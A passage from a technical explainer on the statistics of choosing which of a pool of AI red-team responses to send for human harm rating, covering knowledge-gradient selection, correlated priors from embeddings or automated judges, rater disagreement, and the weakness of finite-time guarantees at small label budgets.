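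Raters may not share a scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, assume only that each rater turns perceived severity into a score in their own way, with more severe items tending to get higher scores. They compared scores from 0 to 4 that diverse crowd raters gave to AI-generated images with the verdicts of trained raters who followed guidelines. Latinx and East Asian groups separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores corresponded less closely to greater severity under the guidelines. KG would treat a rise from 1 to 3 as two more points of harm, yet for East Asian raters the share of unsafe images did not consistently increase over that range.

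A team can reduce the problem by describing the consequences each score stands for and deciding in advance how much more it would pay to find a 10 than an 8. It should then use those amounts in the knowledge gradient formula instead of the raw scores.

### When disagreement is not error

The normal model treats every departure from the average rating as noise, but some departures are evidence of who is harmed. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe, including 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters.

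If half of each group calls a second response unsafe, that response rates as more harmful than the lynching conversation when all the raters are White, and less harmful when all are Black. In a pool drawn from these two groups, the order changes when Black raters make up about 41%. The evaluator therefore determines which response ranks as worse by recruiting the raters, before KG chooses what to label.

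The psychiatrists' disagreement was similar, though it came from professional outlook. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for how clearly they stated the limits of an AI. This psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the lenient one accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

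An evaluator can remove some of this noise by estimating each rater's leniency. Homan and colleagues fit a model in which a rating depends on the conversation, the rater, the rater's demographic group and a remaining error. Without a term for the rater, a response that happens to go to a strict rater looks worse than it is. But subtracting the strict psychiatrist's average would leave almost nothing to compare, because nearly all of that psychiatrist's scores were the same.

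Some disagreement between raters is error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of a group of language models about a user's intent. Some annotators had not applied the written rules when they flagged death threats with no identifiable target or political criticism of public figures. Better training would probably reduce such errors, but it would not resolve disagreement among raters who understand the rules and object to them.

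Uncertainty sampling can waste many labels on disputes of this kind. Suppose 50 people have rated a response, half giving it a 2 and half an 8. The next rating has a variance of about 9.2. For an unrated response whose true harm has a variance of 4 and whose noise has a variance of 1, the next rating has a variance of 5. A rule that selects the response with the least predictable next rating will keep choosing the disputed one, because further ratings do not make people agree. The boundary form has the same problem if the boundary is at 5, the disputed response's average rating.

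The remedy is to track the two parts of that variance separately. More labels reduce σ², the evaluator's uncertainty about the average rating, but not λ, the disagreement between raters. For the disputed response, σ² is only 9/50 = 0.18. One more rating would reduce it by 0.0035, while a first rating on the new response would reduce that response's σ² by 3.2.

Choosing the largest σ² is better than choosing the largest total, but it still favours disputed responses. If one response has nine times the noise variance of another, it needs nine times as many ratings to reach the same σ². An evaluator who instead chooses the largest reduction in σ² gives it only about three times as many. KG uses the same reduction, and also takes into account whether the response could still turn out to be the worst.

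This saves labels, but it assumes that the goal is to learn the average. A team that wants to find the response most harmful to any one group can keep a separate belief about each group's average rating and define a response's harm as the highest of those averages. If these were the only two groups, the lynching conversation would then score 70% instead of a value between 36% and 70%. KG could then choose both which response to label next and which group to recruit the rater from.

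Dividing 200 labels among five groups would leave 40 per group, and the groups that matter may be narrower than the obvious ones. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or ethnicity alone across their 1,340 conversations, but strong effects in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. A team that grouped its raters only by broad racial categories could average out those differences.

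## How much can one label say about the rest of the pool?

An evaluator who labels 200 of the 10,000 responses at random has a 2% chance of including the most harmful one. No rule can do better, even with perfect raters, if the evaluator can't tell the responses apart beforehand and a rating of one gives no information about any other. The evaluator then never has a reason to prefer one unlabelled response to another, so each new response labelled adds the same 1 in 10,000 to the chance of including the worst. Rating a response a second time uses up a label without adding to that chance.

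Labeling random responses may still find one almost as harmful as the worst in the pool. With perfect raters, the most harmful of 200 random responses ranks about 50th in the pool on average, which is good enough if the top 50 are nearly equally harmful.

To beat 2%, the evaluator needs either starting beliefs that distinguish between the responses or labels that also give information about other responses. Suppose the pool has 100 groups of 100 responses, with large differences between groups and only slight differences within them. One label per group could identify the most harmful group, and the other 100 labels would cover every response in it. Uncertainty sampling by variance would also begin with one label per group, because each label narrows the beliefs about the whole group. But it would then start a second round through all the groups, including the harmless ones, whereas the knowledge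 gradient (KG) would return to the groups with high ratings.

### Updating every mean after one rating

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik extended KG to correlated beliefs in *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* (2009). The evaluator's belief includes a covariance for every pair of candidates. The covariance is positive if finding one candidate worse than expected would mean the other is probably worse too, and negative if it would mean the other is probably milder. A candidate's covariance with itself is its variance.

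Write C(i,x) for the covariance between candidates i and x. When x gets a rating y, the mean of every candidate i changes:

new mean of i = μᵢ + C(i,x) / (C(x,x) + λ) × (y − μₓ)

For x itself, this is the updating rule used so far. Each covariance changes too:

new C(i,j) = C(i,j) − C(i,x) × C(j,x) / (C(x,x) + λ)

In an earlier example, every response started with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the noise variance was 1. One response got a label of 8, which raised its mean to 7. With independent beliefs, all the others stayed at 3, and a label on any of them was worth 0.008 points. If another response has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, their covariance is 2 and its mean rises to 5. A label on it is worth 0.043 points, so the evaluator looks next at responses that resemble the harmful one instead of picking at random.

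To value a label on x, the evaluator has to consider how all the means may move together. The only uncertain quantity is the rating, and its distance from μₓ, measured in standard deviations, is a standard normal variable U. After the label, the mean of candidate i will be

μᵢ + bᵢU, where bᵢ = C(i,x) / √(C(x,x) + λ)

This is a straight line with slope bᵢ. For each value of U, the evaluator selects the candidate whose line is highest, so the KG value is the average height of the highest line minus the highest current mean.

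Mes, Powell and Frazier (2009), in *Hierarchical Knowledge-Gradient for Sequential Sampling*, summarise the exact calculation. The evaluator sorts the lines by slope and discards any that are never highest. Each remaining pair of neighbouring lines contributes

(difference in slopes) × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

where z is minus the gap between their two means divided by the difference in their slopes. The KG value is the sum of these contributions. With independent beliefs, only the labelled candidate's line has a slope, so one pair remains and the sum reduces to the earlier formula.

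Correlated beliefs require much more computation than independent ones. With M candidates, the work before each label grows as M² log M, because the evaluator has to sort M lines for each candidate. For 10,000 responses that is over a billion steps, compared with 10,000 short calculations for independent beliefs, and the covariance matrix has 100 million entries. A modern computer can manage this between ratings, but a pool of a million responses would need a matrix 10,000 times as large.

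### A middling response with the most valuable label

Suppose a model was known to give harmful responses to both role-play prompts and prompts translated into another language. The developer has fixed one of these weaknesses, but the red team doesn't know which. Let W be a standard normal variable that is positive if role-play still works and negative if translation still works.

Response G comes from a role-play prompt and has true harm 6 + W. Response H comes from a translated prompt and has true harm 6 − W. Response J also comes from a role-play prompt. Its request was milder, but its harm depends more on whether role-play works, so its true harm is 4 + 2W. The noise variance is 1.

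| Candidate | Belief mean | Standard deviation | KG value, ignoring covariances | KG value, using covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 6 | 1 | 0.282 | 0.565 |
| H | 6 | 1 | 0.282 | 0.565 |
| J | 4 | 2 | 0.118 | 0.718 |

J is the best candidate to label when the evaluator accounts for the covariances. An evaluator who ignores them would label J last, because its mean is two points below the leaders'. If a rater gives J a 6, J's mean rises to 5.6, G's rises to 6.8 and H's falls to 5.2. If the rating is 2, H's mean rises to 6.8 and G's falls to 5.2. Either rating leaves the evaluator with a candidate, G or H, whose expected harm is 0.8 points higher than before.

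In the formula, the slopes for a label on J are −0.89 for H, 0.89 for G and 1.79 for J. Almost all of the label's value comes from the pair H and G, which contributes 1.79 × 0.399 = 0.714. The pair G and J contributes only 0.004, the value of the small chance that J itself takes the lead.

Uncertainty sampling by variance would also choose J, since J has the largest standard deviation. It would make the same choice even if J were uncorrelated with G and H, although a label on J would then be worth less than half as much as a label on either G or H.

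The example is deliberately extreme, because one unknown fact determines all three harms. In a real pool, each response's harm also depends on factors specific to that response, so one rating reveals less about the others.

### Simulations with correlated beliefs

According to Mes and colleagues, the 2009 method significantly outperformed methods that ignore covariances, but it needs the covariance matrix as an input. They tested what happens without that matrix, using 128 alternatives along a line, with true values that varied smoothly from point to point. They generated 80 problems, at four degrees of smoothness and two noise levels, and ran each policy 25 times on each problem.

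Correlated KG did best, as expected, because it received the exact covariances used to generate the problems. Independent KG had to measure all 128 points once before it could make a useful choice, and its opportunity cost fell quickly only after that. A red team with one label for every 50 responses could not complete that first pass.

The third policy, hierarchical KG, needs no covariance matrix and instead uses averages over groups at several levels. It consistently beat independent KG and random sampling in the early measurements. With little noise and many measurements, independent KG sometimes ended slightly ahead, because hierarchical KG still gave some weight to group averages even after it had good estimates for individual points.

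For a red team, the levels might be the single response, the attack method and the category of harm. The evaluator keeps a separate estimate at each level and combines them, weighting each estimate by

1 / (variance + bias²)

An estimate for a large group has low variance because it uses many ratings, but it may be biased for any particular member. Mes and colleagues estimate this bias as the difference between the group's estimate and the estimate at the narrowest level that has any ratings.

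Suppose nobody has rated a certain response. Responses from the same attack method have an average rating of 6, and the variance of that average is 0.4. Responses in the same harm category have an average rating of 4, with a variance of 0.1. The attack method is the narrower level, so its bias counts as zero and its weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The category's bias is the difference between the two averages, which is 2, so its weight is 1/(0.1 + 2²) = 0.24. The combined estimate is 5.8, close to the attack method's average even though the category's average is more precise.

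The second test was to find the best of 2,725 types of truck driver, described by location, home region and fleet. Hierarchical KG found the best one in all ten runs with fewer than 1,200 measurements, or about 0.44 per alternative. This is encouraging, but it is 22 times the red team's number of labels per alternative. The groups also suited the problem, because nearby regions had similar values.

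With the hierarchical version, the evaluator doesn't have to specify covariances, but the computation still grows at the same rate. Mes and colleagues estimate that the method can handle perhaps thousands of choices, but not millions. For larger pools, they suggest choosing a group first and then a member of that group. In preliminary experiments, this greatly reduced computing time without much loss of performance.

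### Covariances from text

A red team could also estimate how similar its responses are from their text. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If d is the distance between the embeddings of two responses, a simple formula for their covariance is

C = σ² × e^(−(d/ℓ)²)

The length scale ℓ determines how similar two responses must be for a rating of one to inform the estimate for the other. If ℓ is too short, each rating gives information only about its own response, and the 2% limit applies again. If ℓ is too long, the evaluator treats the rating of a response about taxes as evidence about responses on explosives.

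A belief of this kind, with means and covariances that come from a formula, is called a Gaussian process. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use one to predict how badly a model will do on untested prompts. They choose the formula's parameters and adjust the embeddings to make past evaluation results as probable as possible.

If other models have already answered the same prompts, an evaluator can skip the embeddings and calculate the covariances from those models' scores. Two prompts have a positive covariance if the same models tend to fail on both. This method is simple, but it needs many models. The scores of five models can vary in only four independent ways, so an evaluator who took these covariances literally would conclude that a handful of ratings determines the harm of all 10,000 responses. The method's worst-case error bound is informative only if the number of past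 models grows faster than the number of prompts.

Huang and colleagues embed prompts, as do Broadwater and Broadwater, who used embeddings of 1,024 numbers to predict which prompts would fail. Someone ranking fixed responses should embed the response too, because a refusal and a full answer to the same request share a prompt. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that embeddings capture harm and not only subject matter. Its best classifier, trained on embeddings to reproduce human harm labels for programming tasks, reached a mean kappa of 0.854, slightly below the human labellers. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

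Embeddings also reduce the computation. If the covariance is linear in d embedding coordinates, the evaluator can store a d × d matrix instead of one with a row for every response, and update it after each label in about d² steps, or about a million for 1,024 coordinates. The slow part is then comparing the lines of all the candidates.

Red teams that write new prompts during the search have no fixed pool to enumerate. Scott, Frazier and Powell (2011), in *The Correlated Knowledge Gradient for Simulation Optimization of Continuous Parameters*, cover the related case of alternatives that form a continuous range. They approximate the KG value and search for the point where it is highest.

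### Automated judges as a source of beliefs

Covariances let a label on one response update the estimates for others, but the evaluator still needs a starting mean and standard deviation for each response. An automated judge can score all 10,000 responses before anyone reads one. The simplest way to use the scores is to have people rate a small sample and take their average rating at each judge score as the starting mean. The spread of the human ratings around that average, after subtracting the label noise, gives the standard deviation.

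Published figures for how well judges agree with people vary widely. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found a kappa of 0.86 between a Claude model and one human annotator on whether 185 responses contained usable harmful content. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 examples and found a kappa of 0.74 for final responses and 0.71 for the models' reasoning. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

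*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported a much worse result. Compared with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial attacks, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One reason for the difference is that the researchers had people label only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. People called 1,437 of the remaining responses harmful, or about 22%.

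This harder group is what matters for a search, because the responses at the top of the judge's ranking are ones it scored as harmful. If the red team's pool were similar, a person would call about 22% of the flagged responses harmful, so the starting belief should have a mean of about 22% instead of close to 100%.

Judges' accuracy also varies by subject, and judges disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges of different sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, all agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, some of which came from tests of knowledge rather than safety. When judges disagree about a response, the evaluator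 should give it a larger standard deviation.

The judge can also serve as a second, cheaper rater during the search. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2016) describes a version of KG that chooses both what to measure and which source to use, again by value per unit of cost. In the earlier example, a human rating of candidate D, with a noise variance of 1, was worth 0.150 points. A judge's score with a noise variance of 9 would be worth 0.020 points. If a human rating costs $4 and a judge's score costs one cent, the judge's score is worth over fifty times as much per dollar.

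This argument works only once for each response. When several people rate the same response, their errors partly cancel, but a judge that scores a response wrongly will probably make the same error again. If the judge were wrong, an evaluator who treated ten of its runs as ten independent ratings would soon be certain of the wrong answer. The same problem arises if the evaluator uses the judge's score to set the starting mean and then counts that score again as a measurement.

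### Dividing the money between people and judges

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how often to pay for the expensive rater when a cheap one scores everything. Let V be the variance of the expensive ratings across responses and E the average squared difference between the two raters. If every response has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best chance is

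√( (cheap cost / expensive cost) × E / (V − E) )

If a rating costs one cent from the judge and $4 from a person, and V = 4 and E = 1, people should rate 2.9% of the responses, or about 290 out of 10,000. With a worse judge, for which E = 3, the share rises to 8.7%. When E is nearly as large as V, the judge adds too little to be worth its cost, and people should rate every response.

The evaluator can improve on this if they know where the judge tends to be wrong. Each response's chance of getting a human rating should then be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. Below that cap, a response with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to get a human rating.

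In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 and reached a given accuracy with about 40% of the usual budget. The expensive rater in that test was another language model. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, giving each response its own chance of being labeled was little better than giving every response the same chance, because the judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between responses.

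Their goal is an accurate average rating, so the policy requests human labels for responses the judge may have rated wrongly, whether or not these could be the worst in the pool. Uncertainty sampling is similar in this way. When no related dataset was available, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 examples to estimate V and E. Labeling that many would use the red team's entire budget, but a smaller pilot could still show which types of response the judge rates wrongly.

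### A type of harm that the judge underrates

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 responses give financial advice, and the judge scores all of them low. The evaluator trusts the judge, so its belief about the harm of each of these responses has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For the other responses, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, except for a leader with a known true harm of 7. The noise variance is 1, and beliefs about different responses are independent. One of the financial responses would ruin anyone who followed it, and has a true harm of 9.

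For a financial response, s is 0.22 and z is −22, so the KG value is less than 10^−100. For an ordinary response, it is about 0.0000017. If the ratings come out as expected, KG selects each ordinary response six times before it selects any financial one, which would take about 57,000 labels.

Uncertainty sampling by variance is no better protected against this error. It labels each ordinary response three times, about 28,500 labels in total, before the variances of the ordinary responses fall to those of the financial responses. Both rules rely on the evaluator's near-certainty about the financial responses.

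The two rules choose different responses if the judge's scores affect only the means. Suppose every response except the leader has a standard deviation of 1. KG would still label each of the roughly 9,500 ordinary responses once before labeling a financial one. Uncertainty sampling ignores the means, so with random tie-breaking, about ten of 200 labels would go to financial responses. If 50 of the 500 financial responses were as harmful as the worst one, those 200 labels would include at least one of the 50 about 64% of the time.

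But a single rating of 9 would not be enough for such a response to be selected, because it would raise the response's mean only from 2 to 5.5, still behind the leader at 7. Uncertainty sampling would then move on to the unlabelled responses, which would be more uncertain. KG would choose the same response again, because another label on it would be worth about seven times as much as one on an ordinary response.

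This suggests choosing some responses at random and leaving the rest to KG. If the team reserves 40 of its 200 labels for random choices, it has an 87% chance of labelling at least one financial response. Dividing the 40 labels among twenty types of harm instead gives two to each. If the judge underrates half the responses of a type, two labels have a 75% chance of exposing the error, but the chance falls to 19% if it underrates one in ten. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give every response some chance of an expensive rating, because their estimate of the average would otherwise be biased. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because people never saw the ones it scored as safe.

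The other remedy is to widen the starting beliefs, which works best when they allow for an error shared by a whole type of response. Suppose the evaluator thinks the judge's scores for financial advice may all be off by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2, and that each response also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A label on a financial response is then worth 0.005 points, and KG chooses it ahead of every ordinary response. A rating of 8 would raise that response's mean to 7 and the means of the other 499 to 6. If the first two ratings are both 2, KG returns to the ordinary responses after using only two labels to check the judge.

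If a pool had several close rivals for the lead, labels on those rivals would be worth more than 0.005 at first, so the check would come later or not at all. A reserved share is safer in that case because it doesn't depend on the KG values.

The same problem arises when the starting beliefs come from other models' scores. Huang and colleagues use only the scores of models that behave like the one under test, and make no estimate if they have fewer than three. A red team could choose not to trust the judge's low scores on any type of response that people have not yet checked.

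The ratings can also expose a bad starting belief. Under the original belief about the financial responses, a rating of 9 is more than six standard deviations above the expected rating of 2. A rating that high has a probability of about one in five billion under the model, so a single such rating is enough reason to widen the beliefs about every financial response.

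## What do the finite-time guarantees promise for a few hundred labels?

The proofs described so far cover the knowledge gradient (KG) with either a single label or infinitely many. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik prove the same two results in *Online Supplement to “The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs”* for beliefs in which a label on one response changes the estimates for others. A team with 200 labels needs a *finite-time guarantee*, a proved bound on a rule's performance after a given finite number of labels.

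Three papers give finite-time bounds for KG. With a few hundred labels and a large pool, none of them rules out a very poor selection, so the evidence for KG at this label count still comes from simulations.

### The most that KG can lose

The earliest bound is in the 2008 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik. It assumes independent normal beliefs and a known noise variance. With N labels, the expected true harm of the response that KG selects falls short of what the best possible rule would achieve by at most

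(N − 1) × c, where c = (largest s in the pool) / √(2π)

Here s is the standard deviation of the change one label will make to a candidate's mean. A label is worth most when its candidate's mean equals the strongest rival's. Then z is zero and the KG value is s/√(2π), so no label is worth more than c. If the team has only one label, KG does as well as any rule. Each of the other N − 1 labels can add at most c to the best rule's result, and more labels never make KG's expected result worse. The gap between KG and the best rule therefore cannot exceed (N − 1) × c.

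Among candidates A to D, C has the largest s, at 1.79, so c is 0.71. For 20 labels the bound is 19 × 0.71, or about 13.6 points on a ten-point scale. Learning all four true harms exactly would improve on selecting A without any labels by at most 0.68 points on average, so the bound is already useless at two labels, when it is 0.71. For 10,000 responses that all start with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, c is the same and the bound for 200 labels is 142 points.

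The bound becomes informative only near the end of a thorough search. If each of the four candidates already had ten labels and the team had two left, KG could lose at most 0.04 points from then on. A red team that can label only one response in fifty never reaches that stage.

### Sixty-three per cent of the best plan

Wang and Powell express their 2016 guarantee as a share of the best achievable gain, where the gain is the expected rise in the highest belief mean. With N labels, KG earns at least

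1 − (1 − 1/N)^N

of that gain. This is 100% for one label, 75% for two, 65% for ten and 63.3% for 200, and it never falls below 63.2%. If the best plan for 200 labels raised the expected harm of the selected response from 3 to 5.5, KG would be certain to reach about 4.6 on average.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodularity*. Let v(S) be the expected gain from a plan S, a list of how many labels each candidate gets. Then v is submodular if, for every plan T that contains all the labels in S and for every candidate x,

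v(S + x) − v(S) ≥ v(T + x) − v(T)

In words, one more label on x adds at least as much to the smaller plan as to the larger one.

The 63% comes from comparing KG with a best plan that uses N labels and has a total gain of 1. The plan's labels contribute 1/N each on average, so under diminishing returns at least one of them would be worth 1/N or more as a first label. KG picks the most valuable first label, so it gains at least that much. The same argument applies to the gain still missing, so each further label adds at least 1/N of it. After N labels, at most (1 − 1/N)^N of the total gain is missing.

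A version of this condition that holds for every possible sequence of ratings would give KG 63% of the ordinary expected gain. Wang and Powell prove that this version fails for every independent normal prior whenever the labels are noisy. Their proof uses a rating that brings the runner-up closer to the leader, which makes a label on the leader more valuable. Among the four candidates, a label on the leader A was worth 0.001 points at first. If B gets a 7.3, its mean rises from 6.5 to 6.9, and a label on A is then worth 0.048. Any rating of B between 6.5 and 7.5 raises the value of a label on A, and the chance of such a rating is about 26%.

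Wang and Powell therefore use a weaker condition, that returns diminish on average over all the ratings a plan might produce. To make the proof work, they also change how they score a rule. Their *prior value* weights the average gain from each plan, had it been fixed in advance, by the probability that the rule ends up with that plan. This leaves out the connection between the ratings and the choices they led to.

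For example, suppose the leader has a known true harm of 6, and responses X and Y each have a true harm of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The team has two noiseless labels and uses the first on X.

| Second label | If X is a 10 | If X is a 0 | Actual expected gain | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rule | X again | Y | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Perverse rule | Y | X again | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The sensible rule labels Y only when it has not yet found a harmful response, and the perverse rule labels Y only when it has already found one. Both label X twice half the time and label each response once the other half, so their prior values are equal. A plan fixed in advance to label each response once has a higher prior value, 3.0. Because prior value is an average over fixed plans, no rule's prior value can exceed that of the best fixed plan. The 63% guarantee therefore compares KG with the best schedule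 the team could write before reading any ratings, using a measure that leaves out any benefit KG gets from responding to those ratings.

Even the weaker condition is hard to confirm. For two candidates, Wang and Powell can check by formula whether a label on one would make a label on the other more valuable. It does not if

(gap between the starting means)² ≤ variance removed from the first belief + variance removed from the second

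If the means are equal, this always holds and returns diminish throughout. If they differ, it depends on the noise. Take two candidates one point apart, each with a belief variance of 1. With a noise variance of 1, one label on each is enough. With raters as inconsistent as the three psychiatrists, whose noise variance was about 4.4 times the belief variance, it takes five labels on each. If the candidates are 1.5 points apart, no number of labels is enough, because the squared gap is 2.25 and the two beliefs have a total variance of only 2. KG is already known to be optimal for two candidates, so this case needs no new guarantee.

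For more than two candidates, Wang and Powell suggest checking the condition by simulation. A quicker test is whether repeated labels on a single candidate have diminishing returns. If they don't, the condition fails. Noisy labels often fail this test because their value follows the S-curve described earlier, in which the first few labels add almost no value.

Giving every response the same starting mean does not solve the problem in a large pool. Suppose every response starts with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, raters are as inconsistent as the psychiatrists, and the team has already rated 199 responses once each. One label on a new response would add about 0.0007 points. Eight labels on that response would add about 0.028 points in total, almost forty times as much. Returns are increasing here, so the 63% guarantee does not apply to this red team.

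### Bounds that start after an unknown number of labels

*On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) criticises the 2016 result on two grounds. First, nobody can verify submodularity in general, and some selection problems violate it. Second, the guarantee is a share of the best possible performance, which is unknown in real problems and hard to estimate, so the team can't convert 63% into points of harm.

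The 2022 paper instead bounds the probability of a wrong selection and the expected opportunity cost directly. It assumes independent normal ratings with known variances, a unique best candidate and no prior information about the candidates. Under these assumptions, both quantities fall exponentially as labels accumulate. The bounds depend on the true gaps between candidates, which the team does not know, but they do not assume diminishing returns.

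The finite-time guarantees hold only after some number of labels T. The paper proves that T exists but describes it as random and "not computable", so a team can't tell whether 200 labels are enough.

The main bounds also build on limits for how KG divides its labels among the candidates. For k candidates and t labels, these limits hold with a probability of at least [1 − q(3t/4)]^k, where

q(x) = 4σ (kx)^(−1/8) × e^(−(kx)^(1/4) / (8σ²))

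and σ is the largest standard deviation of the label noise. For 100 candidates and a σ of 1, the stated probability is as follows.

| Labels | Labels per candidate | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.92 |

These are minimum probabilities, and the true ones may be far higher. KG may well divide 200 labels sensibly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The minimum is also very sensitive to noise. If σ is 2 instead of 1, the minimum probability after 100,000 labels falls from 0.92 to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

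Another theorem in the paper does not use T. It assumes that the evaluator gives every candidate the same number of labels, at least two, before using KG. For 10,000 responses, this first round would take at least 20,000 labels, a hundred times the red team's budget.

The resulting bound is loose even in a small pool. The paper's first test problem has ten candidates, nine with a true value of 1 and one with a true value of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The experiments start with five labels per candidate, which gives an upper bound of 1.91 on the probability of a wrong selection. That bound is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. Getting it below 5% takes 28 initial labels per candidate, or 280 in total.

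The upper bound counts only the labels from the opening round, so it would be the same if the evaluator continued with uncertainty sampling. For uncertainty sampling by variance, a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. With equal starting variances, that rule gives each of the ten candidates 20 of the 200 labels. The difference between the best candidate's average rating and another's then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/20. The chance that a given candidate's average exceeds the best candidate's is about 0.08%, so the chance that any of the other nine does is at most 0.7%.

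On this small problem, uncertainty sampling has a far stronger guarantee than anyone has proved for KG. Its guarantee is easy to prove because the ratings do not affect which outputs it selects for labeling. Uncertainty sampling may still need more labels than KG to reach the same accuracy.

In the paper's experiments, KG's error rates and label shares stayed within the calculated bounds. The bounds on label shares were tighter when the best candidate was further ahead and looser when the noise was greater. These experiments had ten or twenty candidates, so they test the mathematics only for small pools and provide no evidence about a pool of 10,000.

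### Limits that apply to every rule

A better proof might strengthen the guarantee for KG, but other results limit what any rule can promise. Computer scientists call the problem *best-arm identification with a fixed budget*, where an arm is what this account calls a candidate. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, measure the difficulty of a problem by

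H = sum of 1/gap² over all candidates except the best

Each gap is the difference between a candidate's true value and the best candidate's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the red team, the "best" candidate is the most harmful response.

They cite an earlier result that, leaving out constant factors, every rule with T labels has a probability of error of at least

e^(−4T/H)

on some problem of difficulty H. This is true even if the evaluator knows H in advance.

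In a pool that looks easy, 90% of all qualified raters would flag the worst response as harmful and only 5% would flag each of the other 9,999. Every gap is 0.85, so H is 9,999/0.85², or about 13,840. With 200 labels, the bound on the chance of selecting the wrong response is e^(−0.058), or 94%. Reducing the bound to 5% takes about 10,400 labels, roughly one for each response. This agrees with the earlier argument that 200 labels give a 2% chance of reading the worst of 10,000 indistinguishable responses.

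Such a bound applies to a rule's performance across many pools, including the one that suits it least. An evaluator who starts from an automated judge's scores can do much better than 94% whenever the judge ranks the worst response near the top, but must do badly on some other pool where the judge ranks it near the bottom. With only a few hundred labels, any useful assurance therefore has to come from evidence about the judge.

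Near ties also inflate the measure H. A runner-up only 0.01 behind the worst response adds 10,000 to H, although selecting it by mistake would have an opportunity cost of just 0.01. A team that cares about opportunity cost need not be discouraged by a large H if it comes mostly from near ties.

Carpentier and Locatelli proved that when the evaluator does not know H, no rule can achieve an error of about e^(−T/H) on every problem. Many researchers had expected such a rule to exist. On some problems the exponent must be smaller by a factor of log K, where K is the number of candidates. For 10,000 responses the natural logarithm is 9.2, so not knowing how hard the pool is can multiply the number of labels needed by roughly nine.

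However, the theorem is of little use for small budgets. It has a constant of 400 in the exponent, and its conditions require a large T. With ten candidates, it applies only to budgets of about 18,700 labels or more.

Later work has not removed this limit. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) still presents the 2016 bound as a key difference between sampling with a fixed budget and sampling until a fixed confidence is reached. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (2023) also reports that no single rule can match the error rate of the best *static* rule on every problem, particularly when there are many candidates. A static rule fixes each candidate's share of the labels in advance.

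The exact rate at which errors can fall is unsettled. Garivier and Kaufmann conjectured a lower bound in 2016, but *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that no proof is known and cites work suggesting that no rule can attain the bound.

### Estimating a harm rate from labels chosen for a search

After the search, the team may want to use its 200 ratings for other purposes, such as estimating the share of the pool that is harmful. The ratings can't be used for this as they stand, because both KG and selection by a judge's ranking favor the responses that look worst.

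Suppose the judge flags 500 of the 10,000 responses, and people would call 22% of the flagged responses and 1% of the rest harmful. The pool then contains 110 + 95 = 205 harmful responses, or about 2%. If the team labels 150 flagged responses and 50 others, it expects 33.5 harmful verdicts. Dividing these by 200 gives a harm rate of almost 17%, more than eight times the pool's actual rate.

If the team picked at random within each group, it can correct the estimate by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged response had a 150 in 500 chance, so its label counts for 3.3 responses, while an unflagged one had a 50 in 9,500 chance, so its label counts for 190. The weighted count of harmful responses is then correct on average, at 33 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 190 = 205. But the estimate is unstable, because one harmful verdict on an unflagged response adds 1.9 percentage points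 to the estimated rate.

This correction doesn't work with plain KG. At each step, every candidate except the one KG chooses has zero probability of selection, so its weight would be one divided by zero. Choosing some of the candidates to label at random, with known probabilities, fixes this. The reserve of 40 random labels that protects the search against a bad judge can also serve this purpose.

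The judge's scores can make the random labels go further. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, developed a method for choosing the best of many language models on a fixed benchmark. Their algorithm decides which model to test next from the results so far, but picks the benchmark question at random from those the model has not yet answered. They predict the missing scores from patterns across models and questions, and estimate a model's average over n questions as

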